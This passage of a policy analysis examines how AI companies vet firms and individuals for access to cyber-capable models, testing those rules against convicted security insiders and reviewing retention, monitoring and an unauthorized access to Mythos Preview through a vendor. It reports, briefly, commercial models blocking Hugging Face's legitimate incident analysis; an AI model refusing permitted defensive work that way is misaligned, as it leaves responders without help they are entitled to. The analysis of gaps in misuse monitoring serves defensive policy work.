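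Anthropic then looked for ways to share the model's results without giving customers direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model toward harmful work. A customer who receives only a suggested patch has far less opportunity to do that. From August, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could have Claude Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of flaws and fixes. The argument for limiting access is sound but incomplete, because a list of unfixed flaws is also useful to a thief.

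Direct access has since become much wider. In October Anthropic reorganized its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, all of which include recent Mythos models. This is how Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* described them on December 2:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Penetration tests and exploit development | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
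| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Users per organization | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual researcher with a paid account can now apply to use a Mythos model and may hear back within two days. In April, only a few dozen organizations could use one. Anthropic sets the safeguards by tier, and an individual gets only the most restricted tier. Project Glasswing's members move to Specialized Access and don't need new approval for the models they already use.

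Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government". The program page doesn't name the agency or specify who decides if Anthropic and the agency disagree.

Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and anything the user openly describes as malicious. A ransom note is fairly easy to recognize, but a criminal break-in is harder to identify when the user describes it as an authorized test.

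### What a testing firm has to show Anthropic

Anthropic publishes more of its criteria than OpenAI or Google does. The person applying on a firm's behalf must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. The firm gives its legal name, address and registration number. Persona handles these checks.

A penetration testing firm that wants Red Team Access must then provide one of several proofs in its own name. These include an accreditation from a recognized body such as CREST, full membership of an international forum of incident response teams, or a recent credit for finding a flaw in the public CVE catalog. Smaller firms without any of these can qualify with all of the following:

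- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about their testing services
- at least two testers with professional certifications in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

Meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee approval. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and says that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Such evidence is a better test of a firm than reviews or endorsements, which MonsterCloud had plenty of. But all of it is about whether the firm exists and can do the work. An accreditation may also require certain standards of conduct, but a CVE credit shows only that someone at the firm found a flaw.

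For the two higher tiers, the firm must also attest that it has certain security controls, including background checks. The firm carries out these checks itself and, as far as the program page shows, Anthropic takes its word for it. The page doesn't specify what a background check must cover and leaves the details of the security requirements to a separate article.

Only members of the team named in the application may use the higher tiers. An in-house team has to give Anthropic its name, leader and approximate headcount, but a list of members isn't among the page's requirements. A firm can add a new hire without reapplying if it stays within the limit and the person meets the security requirements. If it exceeds the limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its teams there lose access until it is back within the limit.

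Defense Access can be much looser. On the Team plan, approval automatically covers every user, so at a company with 40 people on the plan, one person shows an ID and all 40 get access, including any in accounts or sales. Larger customers can choose who gets access. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that Anthropic issues a grant to the organization, which must then assign it to a group of people.

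Approval covers a firm's work on its own systems. To use Claude on a client's systems, the firm needs a second approval for each service it sells, and a named company officer must sign off. The firm's staff must operate the model and review the results, and the client gets only the finished work. The client therefore depends on the honesty of testers whom neither it nor Anthropic chose.

The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* said the company was also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because of the greater risk that they would pass on or repurpose the capabilities. An exploit developer such as Trenchant would presumably have fallen into that group.

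### Google's approved partners

In July, Google also reserved its new security model for governments and trusted partners without publishing its selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). In September, it launched the Fairwind Program, which had more than 650 partners and offered a newer model, according to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026).

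Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* outlines the checks. Google reviews each organization's security history and "record of ethical operations", but doesn't explain how it would learn about misconduct that never became public. Organizations apply through their Google Cloud account team, which may suit large companies better than a firm of five testers.

Google requires approved organizations to limit access to their internal security, incident response or penetration testing teams, and to track what employees do with it. This is a sensible rule that OpenAI and Anthropic don't state as plainly in their public guidance. Google doesn't say in its outline whether it inspects the records.

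### The firm or the person?

All three companies check firms, and OpenAI and Anthropic also verify people who apply on their own. None describes checking every employee who will use the model through an approved firm.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the firm | Business verification and an internal review | Business verification, plus proof of security work for Red Team Access | Security history and ethical record |
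| Check on people applying alone | Identity verification | Photo ID and possibly a selfie | No individual route described |
| Check on each user at an approved firm | None described | None described, but the firm attests to background checks for the higher tiers | None described |
| Who picks the users | The firm | The firm, within a limit for the higher tiers | The firm, from its security teams |

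As a result, the AI company may know least about the people with the most permissive access. A freelance researcher must show Anthropic a passport or similar document to get its lowest tier, but a penetration tester whose employer has Red Team Access can use a less restricted model without showing Anthropic anything, unless that tester submitted the application.

This arrangement makes sense because a firm has a reputation and contracts to lose, can supervise its staff, and has usually met them. An AI company that tried to vet every employee of every customer would also face the base-rate problem described earlier. But the arrangement means the AI company relies on the firm's hiring checks, which found nothing on Martino or Williams.

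These companies' checks on individuals are also modest. They establish that the applicant is a real person with a genuine document. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, and it doesn't mention a criminal-record search. OpenAI refers to "identity and trust verification" without defining trust verification. Knowing someone's real name should deter some misuse and would help investigators afterward, but a valid passport doesn't show whether an applicant is honest.

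Limiting the number of users reduces the risk at each firm. At the assumed base rate of 1 in 10,000, a team of 75 has about a 0.7% chance of including an offender, and a team of 25 has about a 0.25% chance. But if 500 firms each gave 75 people access, and offenders were distributed among them at random, the chance of at least one offender having access across the program would be about 98%.

### When the provider keeps no records

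Some customers have zero data retention, which means the AI company keeps no record of their requests. Security firms have a strong reason to want this, because their requests may describe unfixed flaws in a client's network, and a provider that stored those requests would be an attractive target for thieves.

The arrangement also makes misuse harder to detect. An employee could spread an attack over 30 requests in a month, each of which looks like routine testing. An automated filter can still examine each request as it arrives, but nobody at the AI company can go back and read all 30 together. If a victim comes forward later, the only remaining records may be the security firm's own, which could be good enough if the firm is honest and keeps careful logs but would be of little use if its owner were the offender.

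Anthropic at first excluded organizations with zero data retention, according to an early version of its application form, *Cyber Use Case*. It now requires everyone in the program to let it keep data, except organizations that already have an exemption for its Mythos or Fable models (Fable is the version for general use). Exempt organizations can use the program without retention for internal work.

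By default, Anthropic also requires that people be able to review automated safety flags. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support such reviews, so Anthropic generally doesn't offer the program there, though customers with the exemption can use it. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations store the data in cloud systems they control, which could reduce the risk of keeping secrets in one central store. How well this works for oversight will depend on when Anthropic can look at the data and whether the customer can delete it first.

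OpenAI's Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, which customers must request separately. Projects with zero data retention generally need Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber. The name suggests a way to screen requests for misuse without keeping them, but OpenAI's onboarding guide doesn't define the term, so customers can't tell from the guide how much oversight remains. In its outline of the Fairwind Program, Google promises to protect customer data but doesn't say how long it keeps that data.

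### The April leak of Mythos Preview

On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small online group had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. The group met in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, to collect information about unreleased AI models.

Anthropic confirmed only part of this. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It also said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor's environment, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

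According to Bloomberg, one member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic, which helped the group get in, and the members then guessed where the model was located online. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the guess drew on information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Bloomberg also reported that the group hadn't used the model for cyberattacks and described its motive as curiosity.

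The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are fairly strong evidence that it had access. Its claims are much weaker evidence of its motives. If the dates are right, the group used one of the most restricted AI models for two weeks, and Anthropic either didn't notice or failed to stop it.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He estimated that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have obtained the model, but the only evidence he offered was how easily the group got in.

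Lindner's worry about numbers applies to any program that approves whole firms, but it doesn't quite explain this leak. According to Bloomberg, access came through a supplier to Anthropic, not through one of the companies Anthropic had chosen to receive the model. Even thorough checks on customers don't cover a supplier's staff. An IP allowlist like the one OpenAI now uses for GPT-6 Cyber could have blocked someone who knew only the model's address, but perhaps not someone already working inside the supplier's systems.

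## Which AI access rules would have stopped the known offenders

OpenAI opened its trusted access pilot in February 2026, more than two years after Ryan Goldberg's last known attack and about eight months after Peter Williams sold his last known exploit. There is no public sign that either man used a permissive AI model, so the question of whether today's access rules would have stopped them is hypothetical.

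Angelo Martino, Pepijn van der Stap and Zohar Pinhasi are also useful test cases. Goldberg, Martino and Williams pleaded guilty, and a Dutch court convicted van der Stap. Pinhasi has pleaded not guilty to fraud, so the claims about him here are prosecutors' allegations. The test assumes that each man has the same job today, that his firm applies for a permissive model, and that he uses his work account whenever a model could help with the crime. The last assumption makes the rules look more effective, because a criminal could use a model without checks instead.

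In the table, "refused" means the check would have kept the man from using the model for his crime. "Exposed" means somebody would have noticed the crime while it was under way, and "identified" means only that investigators could later have linked his requests to him.

| | Approval of the firm | Identity check | Record check | Proof of permission for each target | Monitoring of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
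| Goldberg | Passed, probably for defensive work only | Identified | Passed | Refused | Possibly exposed |
| Martino, attacks on strangers | Passed, probably for defensive work only | Identified | Passed | Refused | Possibly exposed |
| Martino, leaks about clients | Passed | No effect | Passed | No effect | No effect |
| Van der Stap | Passed | Identified | Passed | Refused, unless his volunteer work was exempt | Possibly exposed |
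| Williams | Possibly refused because of Trenchant's customers | Identified | Passed | No effect | Identified at best |
| Pinhasi | Possibly refused because of the firm's reputation | Identified | Passed, as far as is publicly known | No effect | Probably no effect |

The identity and record checks would have done little to stop these offenders, because all five men worked under their real names and none is publicly known to have had a conviction at the time. An identity check might have kept van der Stap out for a few months, since OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18 and he was 17 or 18 when his crimes began in August 2020.

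### Goldberg and the owner's permission

Sygnia, where Goldberg managed incident response, would have been easy to approve. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposal to give defenders better AI than attackers, lists incident response firms among the defenders who should get priority. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) urges AI companies to preserve access for incident responders in allied countries even when they cut back everyone else's. Both recommendations make sense, because a responder who loses a tool during an attack can't wait for approval to get it back. But Goldberg would have benefited from them along with his honest colleagues.

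Access limits based on Goldberg's job might have restricted him more than any check on his character. *Asymmetry by Design* recommends matching a model's capabilities to the defender's work, and pairs incident response firms with threat detection and response. Anthropic's tiers follow a similar logic, so Defense Access should have given Goldberg help with analyzing malware but not with breaking into networks, even if nobody suspected him. It's unclear how much this would have mattered, because the court papers don't describe how he and his partners got into the five networks, and BlackCat supplied the ransomware.

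If he had somehow had the less restricted model, proof of permission would have been the best remaining safeguard. It could take several forms, from weak to strong:

- The user promises that the owner of the system has agreed to the test.
- The firm keeps a signed authorization for each test and produces it when the AI company asks.
- The AI company confirms the test with the owner, using contact details that it has found for itself.

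The published rules rely mostly on promises, including OpenAI's ban on unauthorized testing. Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams, which test their own organization's systems by attacking them, to confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. Its published list of evidence for outside testing firms doesn't include that confirmation, even though these firms attack other people's systems. The terms the firms accept may cover this, but Anthropic's separate approval for client work applies to a service, not to each client.

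Someone prepared to extort a medical device company would also lie about having its permission for a test. The table therefore assumes the strongest form of the rule, in which the AI company checks with the target directly. In May 2023 it would have contacted the manufacturer in Tampa, which would have replied that it had ordered no test. Goldberg would have got no help with the attack, and the manufacturer would have learned that somebody was planning one.

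Confirming every test would take a lot of work. If 500 approved firms each carried out 200 tests a year, the AI company would have to confirm 100,000 tests, or about 400 every working day. That seems affordable for a company of this size, particularly as every honest test already has a client's signature. The delay would be a bigger problem for the testers, who often have only a week or two on a client's network.

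Confirming a test with the client can also miss a later dispute over its scope, however many staff the AI company has. In the Coalfire case, the client would have told an AI company that the test was genuine, but the argument over its scope came afterwards.

Incident responders would need different treatment because they may start work within an hour of a client's call. One solution is to require proof only when the model is going to act on someone else's live system. A responder who wants help understanding malware on an isolated computer wouldn't have to prove anything. This rule would cover fewer uses, but it would still apply when the model could harm someone else's network.

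### Van der Stap's volunteer work

Van der Stap is a harder case because his volunteer work for the Dutch disclosure institute involved strangers' systems too. A rule requiring the owner's permission every time would have blocked both his thefts and the institute's work.

Anthropic treats independent bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the owner time to fix it, as internal use that every tier covers. This exception is sensible, but van der Stap could have claimed it. His request to examine a company's exposed database would have looked much the same whether he meant to warn the company or extort it.

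Van der Stap's next step, copying the data, was easier to distinguish from a volunteer's work. His extortion depended on having the data, but a volunteer seldom needs to copy a company's entire customer database to show that it is exposed. An AI company could let researchers find and confirm flaws without the owner's permission but require permission before the model collects large amounts of data. Monitoring would also have been more likely to catch him than most of the other offenders, because bulk copying doesn't fit the work he would have described in his application.

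### Crimes that needed no hacking model

Martino messaged BlackCat to tell the gang how much his clients could pay, which required no exploit or technical help. An AI company could have refused him all its security models without affecting these leaks. In his attacks with Goldberg, though, he would have faced the same obstacles as Goldberg. DigitalMint negotiated ransoms and helped victims recover, so it would also have had little reason to request a model for breaking into networks.

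Access rules would also have done little to stop the fraud that prosecutors describe at MonsterCloud. Pinhasi's clients willingly gave him their encrypted files, so he could easily have proved that he had permission to work on them. He allegedly lied to the clients about how he unlocked the files, and an AI company reading his requests would have had no reason to know what he had told them.

Reviewing the firm could have worked better, depending on what the reviewer checked. MonsterCloud was a registered company that police departments had thanked for its work, which might have been enough for basic approval. *Asymmetry by Design* also recommends considering a firm's reputation among security professionals and asking its peers for references. By 2019, a reviewer who called Emsisoft or Coveware would have heard a lot of criticism of MonsterCloud.

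If the charges against Pinhasi are true, rules that relied on his word would not have stopped him. As MonsterCloud's owner, he would presumably have been the officer signing off on client work under Anthropic's rules. He could also have attested that the firm ran background checks, including one on himself. Checking each employee wouldn't have helped much either, because an honest technician with a clean record can work for a dishonest owner.

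### Williams as the person who approves users

Anthropic might have refused Trenchant access, because in October it expressed caution about firms with mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A refusal would have kept the model from Williams even if nobody had suspected him, but also from every honest developer at the firm.

If Trenchant had been approved to use the model, its general manager, Williams, would have been an obvious choice to decide which employees got access, or to appoint the person who decided. He could have given himself an account for plausible reasons. If the AI company had noticed something odd and contacted the firm, the message might have gone to him.

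*Asymmetry by Design* suggests several ways to tighten access to the riskiest models, including approval that expires when a task is finished and secured terminals in controlled facilities. Expiring approval might have left Williams fewer exploits to steal. The terminals would have added little, because Trenchant already kept its code on an isolated network and Williams had full access to it.

Monitoring could even have pointed to the wrong person. If a Trenchant developer had used an AI model to write one of the stolen exploits, the AI company's records would have shown who worked on it but not who later copied the finished file, since copying doesn't involve the model. Investigators who relied on those records would have started with the developers. Trenchant did in fact dismiss a developer who may well have been innocent.

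A second approver would have been more useful, provided that person didn't report to Williams. OpenAI already tells firms to name one person to run their first Daybreak project and another to review the work. An AI company could similarly require two people to choose users and receive misuse alerts, one of them from outside the unit that has the model. L3Harris, Trenchant's parent company, could easily have supplied that person. A firm owned and run by one man, such as MonsterCloud, may have nobody suitable.

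### The case for vetting people

*Asymmetry by Design* makes the fullest proposal for vetting individual employees as well as the firm. Applicants for higher levels of access might have to give details of the employees who would use the model. The AI company, or someone acting for it, could then run background checks on those employees and repeat the checks periodically.

Goldberg, Martino, van der Stap and Williams would probably all have passed the checks, but a list of named users is worth having even if the checks find nobody. An AI company that knows its users can trace a harmful request to one person and remove that person without cutting off 74 colleagues. If it can recognize people when they change employers, it can also stop a barred user from regaining access through their next firm.

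Under organization-level approval, a second approved firm could have hired Martino and given him access to the model during the eleven months between his dismissal and the unsealing of the charge. An AI company that had his name on file could have asked why he left his last job, but only if it knew he had left under suspicion.

OpenAI expects something similar from companies that work for it. OpenAI's *Supplier security measures* require suppliers to verify their workers' identities and screen staff who will handle OpenAI's data before employing them, as far as local law allows. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* require subcontractors to send OpenAI a staffing plan naming the personnel at least 15 days before a job begins. OpenAI could reasonably ask the same of firms that want its most permissive security models, and consultancies that work for large companies are probably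 used to such requests.

### The case for leaving it to employers

Employers see or talk to their staff every week, while an AI company sees a passport photo and some requests. TechRadar's opinion piece *The waitlist is not the control* argues that firms need their own controls because a vendor's approval doesn't determine who can access the model. It proposes five yes-or-no tests for firms to apply before connecting such a model to live systems or data. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that the security of differential access programs depends on the AI developer's own systems, its contractors, and each partner organization's ability to protect its access.

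Neither work argues that AI companies should never check individuals. The companies' own programs show a clearer preference for leaving this to employers, since none of the three companies publicly describes checking each user at an approved firm. Cost is probably one reason. If 500 firms each had 75 users, an AI company would have to vet 37,500 people, plus 3,750 new people each year if a tenth of the users changed jobs. With the error rates assumed earlier, checking the initial 37,500 would flag about 375 innocent users and three offenders.

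Users would lose some privacy. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* notes that an outside company carries out Anthropic's identity checks, but Anthropic is the data controller, which means it is legally responsible for how the personal data is used. Requiring an identity document is fairly easy to justify, but criminal records and personal finances are much more sensitive, and an employee can't freely refuse to provide them if the job depends on access to the model.

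Two of the cases support individual vetting over reliance on employers' judgment, because knowing someone well can make an employer less suspicious. DigitalMint publicly praised Martin while his crimes were still undiscovered, and Trenchant put Williams in charge of its leak inquiry. An outsider would have known less about either man but would also have had less reason to trust him.

The employers' side can reply that an AI company would be a poor judge of individuals because it decides in private. Vaibhav Garg and three colleagues at the cable company Comcast, writing for Aspen Digital in 2026, argue that AI developers alone shouldn't determine who gets advanced access. They are writing about organizations, and Comcast presumably wants to qualify, but their argument seems stronger for individuals. A firm that OpenAI turns down has lawyers and can apply to Anthropic or Google instead. If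 all three barred a penetration tester, that person might struggle to find work.

*Asymmetry by Design* suggests that an independent body could accredit individuals as qualified security experts, partly because an AI company may have conflicts of interest. The body could keep the sensitive records and tell AI companies only whether a person was approved. It would have to test more than expertise, since these offenders easily convinced people that they were competent.

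A very small approved group would keep the vetting manageable, but *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that it would also limit the benefit for defenders and make that benefit depend on the vendor's private choices. The paper favors wider access for verified users, combined with monitoring. Under that approach, keeping a list of names with a basic identity check seems worth the effort. Running a full background check on everyone seems much harder to justify, at least until there is better evidence that such checks find people like the known offenders.

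### Monitoring and the client's secrets

Monitoring might have caught Goldberg or van der Stap, but it is difficult because a filter that looks only at a piece of exploit code cannot tell whether a responder or an attacker sent it. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) calls this the asymmetry problem and cites the example of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After a security incident, Hugging Face reported that commercial models had blocked its analysis of the evidence. Its team switched to GLM 5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on the company's own computers.

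This kept the evidence inside Hugging Face, but it also meant no AI company was filtering the requests. If monitoring is too crude, honest responders will have good reasons to work unmonitored.

A better monitor would check more than a single piece of code, perhaps including the user's role, the systems involved and what the user did over several weeks. Goldberg's attacks should have looked more suspicious in the sixth month than on the first day. But the monitor would have to store the requests, including the client's secrets in them.

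The conflict is especially awkward for response firms because lawyers often tell them to avoid formal reports, as Woods and colleagues found. A responder who asks a model how an intruder got in through software that had gone two years without updates creates a written record anyway, and the AI company may be storing it. The lawyers who direct these investigations will probably want a say in which tools the responders use.

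One way to narrow the conflict is to retain data only from a firm's permissive work. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* said in July 2026 that an organization with zero data retention could do this by setting up a separate workspace with retention turned on. The AI company would then see the riskiest requests without keeping everything the firm did. This protects the firm's ordinary business but still puts the client's network at risk, because the riskiest requests are often about its unfixed flaws.

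A client could instead receive its own copy of everything the model did on its systems. This would not reveal the client's secrets to anyone new, and the client has more reason than anyone to read the log. It would be a good way to catch a tester who exceeded the agreed scope. It would not have helped against Goldberg, because the companies he attacked had never been his clients. When the victim is not a client, the AI company may have the only records outside the attacker's firm.

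Confidentiality terms can change, as they did for Project Glasswing. Anthropic wrote confidentiality into the agreements at its partners' request, then relaxed the terms in May 2026 so that partners could share information about threats with other organizations, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats*. Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress, had asked it to reconsider. Partners may be less enthusiastic about a change that lets Anthropic read more of their work.

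### Reporting a suspected employee

The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their security programs don't seem to specifically require approved firms to report an employee they suspect. The two companies' general contracts come closer to requiring this. The terms for US government buyers that OpenAI had approved in April 2026 make the customer responsible for everything its users do and require it to report unauthorized access promptly. An employee's misuse of a genuine login may not count as unauthorized access, because the employer authorized it. One version of OpenAI's *Business terms* also covers unauthorized use, which fits an insider better.

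Anthropic has a much broader rule for a different group. Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement* obliges partners to notify it immediately of any government investigation or formal allegation involving the partner or its personnel. Suppose the same rule had applied to the employers of these five men:

- DigitalMint would have had to report Martino when the Justice Department called. It suspended his access that day anyway, so the report would have mattered mainly if he had looked for another job.
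- Trenchant might have had to report the leak in October 2024, but it didn't yet know who was responsible. Williams could have helped to write the report.
- MonsterCloud would have had to report its own owner.
- Sygnia would have had to report Goldberg once it learned of the investigation, and van der Stap's employer once it learned of his arrest.

In most of these cases, the duty would have applied only after police or federal agents were involved. It would have spread information that somebody already had, which is still useful when an offender can move to another approved firm.

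A reporting rule would need an exception for cases in which investigators ask for silence, as would a contract clause requiring firms to tell clients about investigations. The firm could still remove the employee's access in the meantime without explaining why to the AI company.

A duty to report mere suspicion would be worse. Under such a duty, Trenchant would presumably have reported the developer it dismissed to the AI company, on the authority of Williams, who was actually selling the exploits. If the AI company had then barred the developer everywhere, he would have lost access at his next job as well because of Williams's crime.

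Suspicion is reasonable grounds for suspending someone's AI access at one firm for a few weeks during an investigation. Barring a person from AI access at every approved firm should require more, such as a criminal charge or the AI company's own records of misuse, and the person should be able to see the evidence and reply. A charge isn't proof, so the AI company should lift the bar if a court acquits the person.

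Garg and his colleagues want such rules settled in advance, including what counts as misuse, who enforces the rules and what the consequences are. Under the terms on its program page, Anthropic has sole discretion to narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies. The page doesn't specify which breaches lead to which penalties. Firms that are not approved can apply again after seven days.
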